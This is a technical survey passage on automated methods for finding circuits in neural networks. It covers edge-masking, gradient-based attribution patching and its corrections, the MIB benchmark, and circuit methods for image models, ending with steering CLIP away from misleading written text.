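The largest model Bhaskar and colleagues tried was CodeLlama-13B, a programming model from Meta with 13 billion parameters and 3,872,820 edges. Its task was to evaluate expressions such as "((not False) and False) or (False and True)". They looked for one circuit using prompts with an instruction and another using prompts with three worked examples.

The instruction circuit has 1,041 edges and gets 79.25% of the expressions right, compared with 82% for the full model. The circuit for worked examples has 1,464 edges and gets 87.25% right, compared with 89.25% for the full model. The circuits share 653 edges, which alone get 72.5% right with the instruction prompt. Bhaskar and colleagues infer that the model uses largely the same mechanism for both prompts. This is plausible because the overlap is far greater than chance would produce. However, the variation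 between seeds on GPT-2 Small makes it hard to say how much of the remaining difference between the circuits is real.

Each run took about 35 hours on 32 H100 GPUs, or some 1,100 GPU-hours, partly because of memory demands. A transformer normally adds every layer's output to the residual stream without storing each contribution separately, but when each edge has its own mask, the program must do so. The result is still hard to interpret. Bhaskar and colleagues traced one pair of heads that seems to combine an operator with the values on either side of it, and offered this as a hypothesis for others to test.

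### Masks on the weights as well

Yu, Niu and colleagues (2024), in *Functional Faithfulness in the Wild*, introduced DiscoGP, which learns masks for individual weights as well as for edges. Its three-part loss favors a circuit that gives the same answers as the full model, is small, and leaves the model no better than chance when removed. The last part is meant to catch what a circuit chosen only for faithfulness can leave out, such as the second of two interchangeable signals.

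DiscoGP also replaces removed values with zeros, because Yu and colleagues consider patching too lenient. They found that the values carried by edges in GPT-2 Small on clean and corrupted IOI sentences have an average cosine similarity of 0.996 (1 means the same direction). They think a patched edge may therefore still carry much of the information that patching is meant to remove. When they zeroed everything outside an ACDC circuit for IOI, its accuracy was only 51.6%, which is about chance. DiscoGP's circuit reached 100% with 2% of the edges and 1.8% of the weights.

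This comparison is less damaging to ACDC than it looks. A good corrupted sentence should differ from the clean one only in the names, so high similarity does not prove that information about the right name gets through. ACDC also chose its edges assuming that the rest of the model would keep supplying ordinary values, while DiscoGP trained its circuit to work with the rest set to zero. The result does show that an ACDC circuit cannot run by itself, but whether it should have to depends on what the circuit is for.

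Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, used DiscoGP to ask how many different circuits a task can have. After finding one for IOI, they ran the search again with a penalty for reusing its edges. The two circuits have 1,158 and 1,289 edges, and both choose the right name every time, but they share only 96 edges, or 4.1% of all the edges found in either circuit. This is a serious problem for any evaluation that treats one circuit as the correct one. I would not rely fully on this result, though, because choosing the right one of two names is a much easier standard than matching the model's whole output. An optimiser free to pick among 32,000 edges may find ways of meeting that standard that the intact model never uses.

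### One policy for many behaviours

All these searches start from nothing for each new behaviour. Khadka (2026), in *MechRL*, trained a single program to prune GPT-2 Small for many behaviours, using reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and reward. At each step the program, called a policy, can remove 1, 3, 10 or 30 edges, remove all the edges leaving one component, or stop. One run of the model then gives the new faithfulness, f, which is 1 for a perfect match with the full model and 0 when every edge is cut. The policy's reward is the change in

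(1 − k/K) − 5 · max(0, τ − f),

where k is the number of edges left, K is the number at the start, and τ is now a target for faithfulness. Removing edges earns a little, and falling below the target costs a lot.

The policy chooses only among the 3,000 edges that EAP-IG, a refinement of EAP, ranks highest, so gradients have already done much of the selection. On nine of ten behaviours, the policy's circuits were at least as faithful as the same number of top-ranked edges. Khadka had to leave out the continuation of repeated sequences, because a faithful circuit for that behaviour would have needed about 16,000 candidate edges.

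The twelve training behaviours are four variants each of IOI, Greater-Than and Docstring. Khadka then tried the policy on seven others, including gendered pronouns, simple syllogisms and the capitals of countries. Without further training, it found circuits with faithfulness between 0.83 and 1.00 on the six other than subject-verb agreement. A short round of extra training on each behaviour, which Khadka calls a warm start, usually improved the circuits. For the simple syllogism, it cut the circuit from 1,175 edges to 290 and raised faithfulness from 0.83 to 0.92. Policies trained from random initial values kept 1.3 to 3.3 times as many edges, even after training for more than twice as long. This is good evidence that the original policy had learned something general about pruning.

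The table compares some of its circuits with ACDC's. A pass is one run of GPT-2 Small. The last three rows show the policy after its warm start.

| Behaviour | ACDC: edges | ACDC: passes | Policy: edges | Policy: passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 211 | 11,918 | 1,123 | 2,528 |
| Greater-Than | 84 | 4,383 | 464 | 2,529 |
| Docstring | 502 | 19,940 | 725 | 2,448 |
| Gendered pronoun | 67 | 4,155 | 390 | 2,422 |
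| Simple syllogism | 108 | 7,682 | 290 | 2,446 |
| Country and capital | 113 | 5,171 | 650 | 2,364 |

ACDC found the smaller circuit on nine of the ten behaviours that Khadka compared. The exception is the last row, where its circuit is small but reached a faithfulness of only 0.72, against 0.89 for the policy. Part of the gap in size arises because Khadka picked the smallest ACDC circuit with a faithfulness of at least 0.9, but trained the policy to stay as faithful as its 3,000 candidate edges allowed, which was often well above 0.9.

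Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026) pursue the same goal in *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* by training a network on examples of correct circuits. They used 25 small constructed models for training and 16 others for testing. On the test models, the network's median area under the recovery curve was 0.946, competitive with ACDC. The largest test graph had 1,520 edges, fewer than a twentieth as many as GPT-2 Small's graph. Training requires known correct circuits, which nobody has for ordinary language models, whereas Khadka's policy needs only a measure of faithfulness.

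Reusing the trained policy has not yet saved any compute. Training it took about 600,000 passes. In Khadka's comparison, the policy then used about 2,500 passes per behaviour, while ACDC averaged some 8,300, so the passes saved would offset the training after roughly a hundred behaviours. This estimate excludes the warm start, which takes another 40,000 passes each time, more than ACDC needs to search from the beginning.

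## Scoring every connection at once with gradients

ACDC has to run the model again for every edge it tests. Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates the effect of patching every edge from three passes through the model. Neel Nanda proposed the approximation it uses, and Syed and colleagues turned that approximation into a method for finding circuits.

Suppose an edge carries the value e on the clean input and e′ on the corrupted one, and let L measure performance. The gradient ∂L/∂e is the rate at which L changes as the edge's value moves away from e. If that rate stayed constant all the way to e′, patching the edge would change L by (e′ − e) · ∂L/∂e. EAP uses this product as the edge's score.

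Because a node's input is the sum of the values on its incoming edges, a small change to any one of them changes the input by the same amount. All the edges into a node v therefore share one gradient, and the score of the edge from u to v is

score of u → v = (z′_u − z_u) · ∂L/∂(input to v),

where z_u and z′_u are u's outputs on the clean and corrupted inputs. One ordinary run, or forward pass, on the corrupted input gives every z′_u, and another on the clean input gives every z_u. One backward pass, the step that computes gradients when a network is trained, gives the gradient at every node's input. GPT-2 Small has 157 nodes that send values and 445 inputs that receive them (three for each head). The scores of all 32,491 edges follow by multiplication, without running the model again.

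Syed and colleagues average each edge's score over many pairs of inputs and keep the k edges with the largest absolute scores, where the researcher chooses k. They compared EAP with ACDC by how well each recovered the hand-found circuits for IOI, Greater-Than and Docstring. EAP had the largest area under the curve on two tasks, and ACDC with KL divergence had the largest on the third.

This result is odd, because ACDC measures the patching effects that EAP only estimates, and the estimates are poor. On Docstring, Syed and colleagues found only a weak relation between EAP's scores and the true effects of patching (R² = 0.27). For the worst outliers, as the activation moved towards its corrupted value, the measure changed quickly at first and then levelled off, so EAP overestimated the effect. Running ACDC on the edges that EAP kept gave better results than EAP alone.

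A recovery curve shows only whether hand-found edges rank above the others, not whether the edges work together as a circuit. On Bhaskar and colleagues' larger IOI dataset, EAP's circuits were much further from the full model than ACDC's.

### When the gradient is zero

EAP can miss an edge completely if the measure is flat at the clean value. Suppose the measure is 1 − ReLU(1 − a), where a is 2 on the clean input and 0 on the corrupted one. Patching a from 2 to 0 lowers the measure from 1 to 0, so the true effect is −1. But the measure is 1 for every a above 1, so its gradient at a = 2 is 0, and EAP gives the edge a score of 0 × (0 − 2) = 0.

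One remedy is to average the gradient over several points between the two values. At a = 0.25, 0.75, 1.25 and 1.75, the gradient is 1, 1, 0 and 0. The average is 0.5, and 0.5 × (0 − 2) gives the correct −1. Researchers first used this technique, called integrated gradients, to find which parts of an input matter to a network.

Hanna and colleagues, in the paper that also gave the faithfulness formula in the first section, combined it with EAP to make EAP-IG. They do not vary the edges' values directly. They blend the model's inputs, using the embeddings, which are the lists of numbers that stand for the tokens. If x is the clean input in this form and x′ the corrupted one, the score is

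score of u → v = (z′_u − z_u) · (1/m) Σ ∂L/∂(input to v), summed over k = 1 to m,

with each gradient taken while the model runs on x′ + (k/m)(x − x′). Hanna and colleagues use m = 5, so the method costs about five times as much as EAP. The answer is still approximate. In the example above, the formula's five points would be 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2, which give −0.8. Blending also makes KL divergence usable, because its gradient is zero only on the clean input itself.

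Blending the inputs changes what the score means. Suppose a is the sum of two signals, each 1 on the clean input and 0 on the corrupted one, as in the case where ACDC found only one of two inputs. Patching either signal alone lowers a from 2 to 1 and leaves the measure at 1, so each edge has a true effect of zero. On a blended input, both signals shrink together. The gradient becomes 1 once a falls below 1, and with enough steps each edge scores −0.5. EAP-IG would therefore keep both edges, although neither score correctly estimates the effect of patching that edge alone.

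That may partly explain a puzzling result from Hanna and colleagues. EAP-IG did not consistently estimate the effects of patching with less error than EAP, but it ranked the most important 50 or so edges more accurately, and its circuits were at least as faithful on all six tasks they tried with GPT-2 Small. Faithfulness was higher by about 0.1 for small circuits on Greater-Than and by at least 0.2 on naming the country that a capital belongs to.

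EAP did worst on subject-verb agreement, where the model has to continue "The keys on the cabinet" with a plural verb. Many of the heads EAP selected had no incoming edges in the circuit, so they received only corrupted information and Hanna and colleagues removed them. This left the circuits with 100 and 200 edges empty. EAP also scored the edge from the input to the first MLP too low, although the task depends on it.

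EAP-IG has limits too. With the logit difference on IOI, both gradient methods levelled off at a faithfulness of about 0.6, while circuits chosen by patching each edge soon passed 0.8.

### Better estimates of a single patch

*RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) introduced relevance patching, which uses two forward passes and one backward pass, as EAP does, but replaces the gradient. The replacement is computed using rules from layer-wise relevance propagation, an older technique for explaining a network's output. These rules treat some of the multipliers inside the network as constants. For example, GPT-2's activation function multiplies its input x by a factor that depends on x. The gradient includes the effect of x on that factor, but RelP leaves it out. RelP also treats attention weights as constants, along with the divisor that keeps the residual stream at a standard scale.

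On 100 pairs of IOI sentences, RelP agreed with true patching better than ordinary attribution patching did across eight models. The improvement was most striking in the MLPs of GPT-2 Large, where the correlation with true patching rose from 0.006 to 0.956. The gains for attention were smaller, and RelP's users must choose suitable rules for each type of model. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that RelP was the best attribution method on MIB, the circuit-finding benchmark, and needed one backward pass, while the paper's version of integrated gradients needed ten.

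RelP would not fix the problem in the example with the flat measure. ReLU multiplies positive numbers by 1 and negative numbers by 0, so holding that multiplier constant gives the same zero as the gradient.

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, correct for the curvature of the measure. If the measure is a² and a goes from 2 to 0, the true effect is −4, but the gradient at a = 2 is 4 and the estimate is −8. Adding half the second derivative times the square of the change, ½ × 2 × (−2)² = 4, gives the right answer. For a component whose value changes by δ, the corrected estimate is

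gradient · δ + ½ δᵀHδ,

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the measure. A second backward pass gives Hδ without the whole matrix. When the change is large, the method can divide it into several steps and correct each one.

Zhang and Wang found that most of the curvature comes from the network downstream of the component being patched, whereas earlier fixes had targeted the component itself. The downstream curvature was 2 to 66 times that of the component's own activation function, and the two were almost uncorrelated.

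The table gives the average error on the five components with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects. The factual task is to recall a fact.

| Model and task | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five-step correction | Integrated gradients, ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, IOI | 18.07 | 12.00 | 2.97 | 3.30 |
| Gemma-2-2B, IOI | 16.53 | 9.07 | 6.58 | 6.63 |
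| Gemma-2-2B, factual | 51.71 | 43.16 | 40.66 | 40.57 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, IOI | 19.78 | 8.42 | 3.54 | Not run |
| Llama-3.1-8B, factual | 53.19 | 50.50 | 48.69 | Not run |
| Pythia-410M, IOI | 22.34 | 47.48 | 18.03 | 17.26 |

The correction works well on IOI in most models but helps little with facts. On Pythia-410M, a single step more than doubled the error because the change was too large for one curve to describe. In GPT-2 Small, a layer 4 head that detects repeated names ranks 7th by its true effect on IOI, and the correction moved its estimated rank from 27th to 12th.

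The extra compute is harder to justify. EAP covers the whole model with a single backward pass, but by Zhang and Wang's count the correction takes two backward passes per head, or ten with five steps. Actually patching that head takes one forward pass. They suggest correcting only the components that a reliability score flags, and report that this kept 97% of the improvement on GPT-2 Small with 28% of the compute. But the score is the size of the correction divided by the size of the original estimate, so computing it requires the one-step correction. Flagging can therefore save compute only on the multi-step version.

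A later paper with the same two authors takes the more direct approach. In *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) observe that a few components account for most of the error and that each component's error is similar across prompts. They run actual patching on a small number of well-chosen components and use the measured errors to adjust the estimates for the rest.

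### The MIB benchmark

All these corrections are meant to estimate more accurately the effect of patching one part by itself. MIB tests the quality of the resulting circuits. Mueller and colleagues use four models: GPT-2 Small, Qwen-2.5 (0.5 billion parameters), Gemma-2 (2 billion) and Llama-3.1 (8 billion). The tasks are IOI, addition and subtraction with numbers of up to two digits, multiple-choice questions about the colour of an object, and ARC, a set of school science questions with an easy and a challenge version. Only Llama-3.1 is tested on all the tasks. Researchers can submit circuits to a public leaderboard, which scores them on hidden test questions.

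Every method produces circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them. Plotting faithfulness f against the share of edges k gives a curve, from which Mueller and colleagues calculate two scores:

- The circuit performance ratio, CPR, is the area under the curve, ∫ f dk. Higher is better.
- The circuit-model distance, CMD, is the area between the curve and 1, ∫ |1 − f| dk. Zero is best.

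CPR suits a search for the parts that help the model answer correctly. CMD suits a search for everything that affects the answer, including parts that work against it. (The distances from perfect faithfulness in the section on choosing the task were CMD scores.)

The table shows CMD for some of the methods and tasks. The learned mask comes from uniform gradient sampling, Li and Janson's method for training a mask over all the edges. One version of EAP-IG blends the inputs, as described above, and the other blends the values inside the model one layer at a time, which takes longer.

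| Method | IOI, GPT-2 | IOI, Qwen | Arithmetic, Llama | Multiple choice, Qwen | Multiple choice, Llama | ARC challenge, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random edges | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Patching every edge | 0.02 | 0.49 | – | 0.36 | – | – |
| Learned mask | 0.03 | 0.03 | – | 0.20 | – | – |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| EAP-IG, inputs | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
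| EAP-IG, inner values | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.37 |

Mueller and colleagues rank EAP-IG with blended inputs first overall. Its lead over plain EAP is slim on CMD, where lower is better. Across all eleven combinations of model and task in their results, it averages 0.068 against 0.075 for EAP, and EAP is better on three. The lead is much clearer on CPR. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) gives CPR scores for the same combinations, and EAP-IG scores higher on all eleven, with an average of 1.56 against 0.93.

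The learned mask did well on IOI but needed too much memory for the larger models. Patching every edge was too slow for those models, and its results on Qwen were surprisingly bad. On Mueller and colleagues' model with a known IOI circuit, it recovered the true edges less well than random scores (0.28 against 0.44, where 1 is perfect), while EAP reached 0.73. Mueller and colleagues had to use fewer examples for exact patching because it is slow, which may explain some of its poor results. They also point out that the effect of patching one edge may poorly predict the effect of patching many together, a problem that better estimates of single-edge effects cannot solve.

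### From scores to circuits

The BlackboxNLP workshop used MIB for a competition in 2025. Three teams entered the part on finding circuits, and two built on EAP scores.

Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, studied how to choose which edges to keep after scoring. They recalculated EAP-IG scores on ten random resamples of the training examples. For IOI in GPT-2 Small, 9.1% of the edges with non-negligible scores were positive in some samples and negative in others, so it was unclear whether those edges helped or harmed the answer. They dropped edges whose scores did not reliably keep the same sign. For circuits judged by CMD, they instead reserved a fixed share of the circuit for edges with positive scores, because ranking by absolute size can include too many harmful edges.

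They also replaced the usual greedy selection, which starts at the output and repeatedly adds the best edge that connects to the circuit so far. They instead used integer programming to find the set of at most k edges with the highest total score, such that every node in the circuit has a path in and a path out. Software can solve this exactly but becomes slow for large models.

The best combinations of these ideas improved four of six test cases on each metric, mostly by small amounts. Qwen's largest CPR gain was on IOI, from 2.27 to 2.51. Exact selection found sets of connections with much higher total scores than greedy selection, but the circuits were hardly more faithful. This is fairly direct evidence that the weak point is the scores rather than the selection method.

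In their *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* paper, Mondorf, Wang and colleagues (2025) used EAP-IG scores as the starting values for Edge Pruning's masks, then averaged the result with the scores from EAP and both versions of EAP-IG. On the hidden test questions for three combinations of model and task, this raised the average CPR from 1.59 for EAP-IG alone to 1.83, while the average CMD stayed at 0.03.

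### Learning a ranking

The method at the top of the leaderboard in September 2026, from *Matryoshka attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026), learns a score for every edge by training. Each training step picks a random circuit size k, converts the scores into a mask with values between 0 and 1 that add up to k, runs the model with edges partly corrupted according to the mask, and adjusts the scores to favour the right answer. Because k varies, one training run ranks the edges for circuits of every size, whereas Edge Pruning needs a new run for each target size. The method is closely related to EAP-IG because, after a single step of ordinary gradient descent, its expected scores are a form of integrated gradients.

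Its average CPR score on the leaderboard was 5.6, and the runner-up's was 1.95. An average of 5.6 means that the circuits' outputs favour the right answer far more strongly than the full model's do. Such circuits help show which parts support the answer but do not reproduce the model's behaviour.

Arora and colleagues themselves criticise CPR because very high values at some circuit sizes can hide low ones at others. They add that it depends too much on large circuits, since those with 50% to 100% of the edges make up half of the area. A random ranking that scores zero until it includes half of the edges still gets a CPR of about 0.25. For the same reason, random edges have a CMD of about 0.75 in the table above.

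*Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, 2026) addresses a problem with scoring parts separately. In the IOI circuit, patching the main name movers does little damage because the backup name movers compensate, so the main group scores lower than the backups (0.14 against 0.74). When the researchers also held some of the later components at their clean values to prevent this compensation, the main group scored higher (1.16 against 0.60).

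Their method, JuntaLearner, patches whole sets of components together. It starts with large sets, learns which components tend to make a set matter, and gradually shrinks the sets to separate the important components from the rest. Holding later components fixed is optional, and it helped most on a Qwen model. On MIB's public test questions, the circuits from a single run without tuning had a better CMD than those released with Matryoshka Attribution. Removing JuntaLearner's circuits also damaged the target task more, even after subtracting the average damage to other tasks.

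## Finding circuits in image models

Researchers have built most circuits for image models by choosing neurons, without separately choosing the connections between them. In convolutional networks, each filter produces a map of where its pattern occurs, and researchers usually treat the filter and its map as one neuron, also called a channel. In the simplest of these networks, a neuron takes input only from the layer directly below, so a search can work through the network one pair of layers at a time.

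Rajaram and colleagues used Cross-Layer Attribution (CLA) to recover the car circuit that researchers had found by hand. To run CLA, the user supplies pictures of a concept, picks a few successive layers and sets k, the number of neurons to keep in each layer. The program then follows five steps.

1. For every neuron m in one layer and every neuron n in the next, compute |a_m| · ∂‖a_n‖/∂a_m, where a_m is the activation of m and ‖a_n‖ is the overall strength of n's map. Average this score over the pictures.
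2. In the first layer, keep the k neurons with the highest total score towards the whole of the next layer.
3. In each later layer, keep the k neurons with the highest total score from the neurons already chosen in the layer below.
4. Go back down through the layers, choosing again in each one the k neurons with the highest total score towards the chosen neurons above. Then go up again as in step 3.
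5. Repeat step 4 until the set of neurons stops changing.

The sweeps are necessary because step 2 picks neurons before the program has any information about which neurons above them matter.

A neuron scores highly only if it fires on these pictures and influences the next layer. For example, a neuron with an activation of 10 and a gradient of 0.1 scores 1, while one with an activation of 0.2 and a gradient of 2 scores only 0.4, despite its much stronger connection. When activations are positive, the score is a linear estimate of how much n's activation would fall if m's were set to zero. CLA thus resembles EAP with zero as the replacement value, except that it measures the effect on a neuron in the next layer instead of on the model's output.

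CLA therefore needs no corrupted pictures and can look for a concept that is not one of the model's classes. But it does not check whether the chosen neurons affect the final answer. CLA also tends to leave out neurons that inhibit others, because their gradients, and so their scores, are negative.

For the car circuit, Rajaram and colleagues used 100 photographs, 25 each of cabs, minivans, pickups and sports cars. With k = 5 and three layers, CLA returned 15 neurons. Four were the neurons of the original circuit, and they report that the other 11 also respond to cars. Five of the 15 are in the layer after the car detector, where researchers studying the network by hand had found the car feature spread over neurons that mostly detect dogs. The two findings are compatible if some of these neurons respond to both cars and dogs.

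### Composite pictures and traffic lights

To test CLA, Rajaram and colleagues built a dataset called CatFish. Each picture has two small ImageNet photographs on a plain background, and its class is the pair of concepts shown, such as "tabby-pajama". There are 20 classes, made from 10 concepts. They retrained InceptionV1 on 60,000 of these pictures. To find the neurons for each concept, they then ran CLA on 25 pictures that showed the concept twice.

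They then cut the connections between the circuit's neurons in the first two of the three layers they studied. To do this, they set the circuit's neurons in the lower layer to zero, let the upper layer respond, and restored every upper-layer neuron outside the circuit to its normal value, so that the change affected only the circuit's neurons there.

Cutting the neurons with the largest activations lowered accuracy on classes that contained the concept, and cutting CLA's neurons lowered it much more. The two methods chose largely different neurons. Some neurons evidently activate strongly for tabby cats but have little effect on later layers, and CLA's gradient term gives these a low score. The neurons with the largest weights had hardly mattered, so neither a large weight nor a strong activation seems enough by itself to show that a neuron is important.

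The damage was also specific. With the sports car circuit cut, the model responded to a picture of a sports car and a loafer by giving roughly equal probability to every class that included a loafer. This is more informative than the fall in accuracy, because general damage would also have made the model confuse the loafer with other things.

CatFish is a limited test because it fixes which concepts a picture contains but not which neurons the network uses to detect them. It therefore cannot show whether CLA found all the right neurons, which a compiled tracr model could. The two photographs also never overlap, which probably makes the concepts easier to separate than in an ordinary scene.

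A second experiment used CLIP, OpenAI's model for matching pictures with text. Writing in a picture can mislead CLIP, which may label an apple as an iPod if someone tapes a note saying "iPod" to it. Rajaram and colleagues added text naming the wrong colour to pictures of traffic lights, then had CLIP classify the lights as red or green. To find the neurons that respond to the text, they ran CLA on other ImageNet pictures with "red traffic light" or "green traffic light" written on them. They then set the circuit's neurons to zero and held the rest at their normal values.

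Rajaram and colleagues removed 6% of the edges in one layer of CLIP, and accuracy on the misleading pictures rose from 3% to 87%. Guessing would give 50%, so CLIP's answers had matched the text almost every time and afterwards mostly matched the light. This is a large effect for a circuit found from 50 pictures. But they tried three layers and a range of circuit sizes and don't report using separate pictures to choose among them, so 87% may be somewhat optimistic. The test also covers only two labels, so it doesn't show how much the change harms CLIP's other abilities.

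Rajaram and colleagues name the fixed number of neurons per layer, k, as CLA's main limitation. A concept might depend on two neurons in one layer and twenty in the next. However, the circuit changes gradually with k. When they increased k in small steps, each circuit had an overlap of at least 0.85 with the one before, where 1 means identical.

### Circuits for a filter, a class or a single picture

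Hamblin, Konkle and Alvarez (2022), in *Pruning for feature preserving circuits in CNNs*, start from one filter and trace the connections it needs back to the pixels. They score each kernel, the grid of weights between two filters. At each position, they multiply the kernel's output by the gradient of the target filter's response and take the absolute value, then they average over positions. Because of the absolute value, inhibitory connections can also score highly. They keep the highest-scoring kernels and set the rest to zero.

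Hamblin and colleagues tested this on four types of convolutional network by comparing each filter's responses to 2,000 images before and after pruning. Pruning by gradient-based scores preserved the responses better than pruning by weight size. One filter in AlexNet, an early image classifier, responded in much the same way with only 13 of the 12,864 kernels that lead to it. This circuit was small enough to draw in one diagram, which showed that the filter mainly detects a magenta dot to the right of centre. Its feature visualisation had suggested something far more complicated. Other filters lost much of their behaviour when their circuits were pruned to a similar size.

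The method can also find the circuit behind a filter's response to particular pictures. Another AlexNet filter responds to both terrier faces and metal cylinders. Hamblin and colleagues pruned the network once to preserve the filter's responses to terriers and once for cylinders. At small sizes, each circuit kept the intended responses and lost the others, and the two circuits shared little beyond the first layer. When they instead divided the pictures at random, the two resulting circuits were nearly the same. This is good evidence that the filter combines two separate computations rather than detecting a feature that terriers and cylinders share.

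Hamblin and colleagues had to sort the pictures into groups before pruning. *PURE* (Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues, 2024) sorts them by circuit instead. It takes the 100 pictures that activate a neuron most, measures how much each neuron in the layer below contributed (its activation times the gradient), and groups pictures with similar contributions. For one ResNet-50 neuron, this separated pictures of lipsticks from pictures of boars. The user still chooses the number of groups.

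A concept can also be spread over many neurons. *Visual Concept Connectome (VCC)* (Kowal, Wildes and Derpanis, 2024) therefore uses patterns of activation as nodes. The method takes about 50 pictures of one class, a network and a list of layers. At each layer, it divides the pictures into regions with similar activations, then groups similar regions from different pictures. The average activation of each group represents a concept, such as a wheel or a patch of asphalt.

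To connect two concepts, the program uses gradients to estimate whether a small shift towards the earlier concept would bring the later layer's activations closer to the later concept. The edge's weight is the share of the later concept's regions where the shift would do this. A weight of 1 means that the earlier concept always helps, though possibly only a little. Covering four layers took 15 minutes on average on one GPU, and covering every layer took 36 hours.

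Kowal and colleagues found that convolutional networks and transformers both end with about two concepts per class, typically the object and its background. They also examined a case in which ResNet-50 misclassified a tricycle as a rickshaw. The regions with the wheels and handlebars were closest to tricycle concepts, but the background and a folding hood were closest to rickshaw concepts. They suggest this as a possible cause.

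Kwon, Lee and Choi (2025), in *Granular Concept Circuits*, divide the analysis more finely. Their method can start from a single picture and returns many small circuits, one for each neuron whose activation is in the top 1% compared with other pictures. From each of these it works forward, and connects two neurons in successive layers if they meet two conditions:

- Setting the earlier neuron to zero weakens the later one unusually strongly.
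- The pictures that activate the earlier neuron most also tend to activate the later one, more than is average for that layer.

The second condition is meant to limit each circuit to one recognisable concept. A photograph of a scoreboard produced 17 circuits, including ones for sky, flags and a clock.

Kwon and colleagues tested all the circuits for a picture together by setting their neurons to zero. Across four convolutional networks, the average output score fell by 8.6 from about 18, compared with a fall of 2.4 when they zeroed the same number of random neurons. In three transformers, average accuracy fell from 73.6% to 39.7%, while zeroing random neurons left it at 72.8%. They also showed 33 people circuits from their own method and from Kowal and colleagues' method, and 70% found the circuits from Kwon and colleagues' method more meaningful and diverse.

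| Method | Takes | Returns |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-Layer Attribution | Pictures of a concept, successive layers, neurons per layer | One set of neurons, with a score for each connection |
| Feature-preserving pruning | A filter or other feature, pictures, a target size | The kernels that the feature needs |
| Visual Concept Connectome | About 50 pictures of a class, chosen layers | A weighted graph of concepts, each spread over many neurons |
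| Granular Concept Circuits | One or more pictures | Many small circuits of neurons, each meant to represent one concept |

Kwon and colleagues call a circuit faithful if removing it does a lot of damage, not if it can do the job alone. Of the four methods in the table, only feature-preserving pruning comes with a test of the circuit alone. A circuit can fail one test and pass the other: removing a neuron that every class depends on does great damage, but that neuron alone recognises nothing. All four methods also depend on the example pictures. (A later section describes ResNet circuits with guarantees against changes to the examples.)

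### Edges in a vision transformer

Vi-CD, by Żukowska and colleagues, applies ACDC's edge-by-edge search to vision transformers. ViT-B, one of the two models they studied, has 12 layers with 12 heads each, like GPT-2 Small, so the usual way of drawing the graph gives both models 32,491 edges.

Vi-CD reduces the number of edges by using a shared attention input. An earlier node then has one edge to the attention heads of a later layer, instead of the usual 36 (three for each head).

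| Edges into | Separate inputs | Shared input |
|---|---|---|
| Attention heads | 31,320 | 870 |
| MLPs | 1,014 | 1,014 |
| The output | 157 | 157 |
| **Total** | **32,491** | **2,041** |

Each layer's shared input receives one edge from the model's input and 13 from each earlier layer (12 heads and an MLP). With 12 layers and 66 pairs of an earlier and a later layer, the total is 12 + 13 × 66 = 870 edges. Overall, the graph shrinks about sixteenfold.

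Removing a shared edge cuts off a signal to all 12 heads at once, so the search has to keep the edge if even one head depends on it. Edge counts therefore can't be compared directly with those for text models.

Żukowska and colleagues searched for a circuit for each class and measured how often the circuit alone classified pictures of that class correctly. On ViT-B, Vi-CD's circuits were almost perfectly accurate with under 10% of the edges, or about 200 at most. EAP-IG needed about ten times as many edges for similar accuracy, and EAP did little better than removing edges at random. Both gradient methods used the same reduced graph. On OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, their circuits also had low accuracy until they were much larger.

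Vi-CD clearly performed better, although accuracy on a single class is a lenient measure (see the section on testing circuits). It also used more compute, and Żukowska and colleagues say that the largest vision transformers would need a more efficient search.

### What related classes share

Circuits for similar classes share more edges. In OpenCLIP, the circuit for the Pembroke corgi overlaps more with the one for the Cardigan corgi than with the one for revolvers. The revolver circuit overlaps most with those for rifles and assault rifles. This is some evidence that the circuits reflect how the model processes pictures, since the search had no information about which classes are alike. A controlled test would give stronger evidence, because similar classes also have similar photographs, and circuits for a single class vary with the photographs used to find them.

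Żukowska and colleagues also merged the circuits of two classes and found that the merged circuit could classify pictures from both without a further search. When they searched directly for a circuit that handles two classes, most of its edges also appeared in the separate circuits for the two classes. They conclude that telling two classes apart reuses the pathways for recognising each one.

Alternatively, much of a class circuit may be used to recognise objects in general. Shared edges are also more common because an edge counted as part of a class if it appeared in any of that class's repeated runs. An edge used for both corgis and revolvers can carry different signals for each, so a list of edges does not show where the model tells them apart.

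### Steering away from written words

Żukowska and colleagues then used circuits to defend OpenCLIP against misleading text in images, as Rajaram and colleagues had done for traffic lights. They chose 13 words that often misled the model, such as "orange" and "church", and added them to ImageNet pictures in three layouts: large text, many small texts, and text around the border. They used Vi-CD to find the circuits through which the text affected the model's answer.

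Instead of removing a circuit, they subtracted the effect of the writing from the signals in it. For each component and each patch of the picture, they averaged the difference between its activations with and without the writing, after scaling the activations to the same length. This gives a direction v. When the model processes a new picture, an activation h becomes

h − α · max(0, c) · v, where c = ⟨h, v⟩ / ‖v‖².

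The number c measures how much of v is in h (the original formula adds a tiny constant to avoid dividing by zero). With α = 1, the subtraction removes that part completely. If c is negative, h stays as it is.

The table gives the results before and after steering. Attack success is the share of pictures for which the model answered with the written word.

| Layout | Attack success | Accuracy with writing | Accuracy without writing |
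|---|---|---|---|
| Large text | 39.1% → 2.8% | 34.7% → 50.0% | 57.0% → 55.8% |
| Small texts | 39.4% → 1.6% | 34.7% → 49.1% | 57.1% → 55.7% |
| Border | 39.5% → 3.1% | 34.4% → 45.0% | 57.1% → 49.9% |

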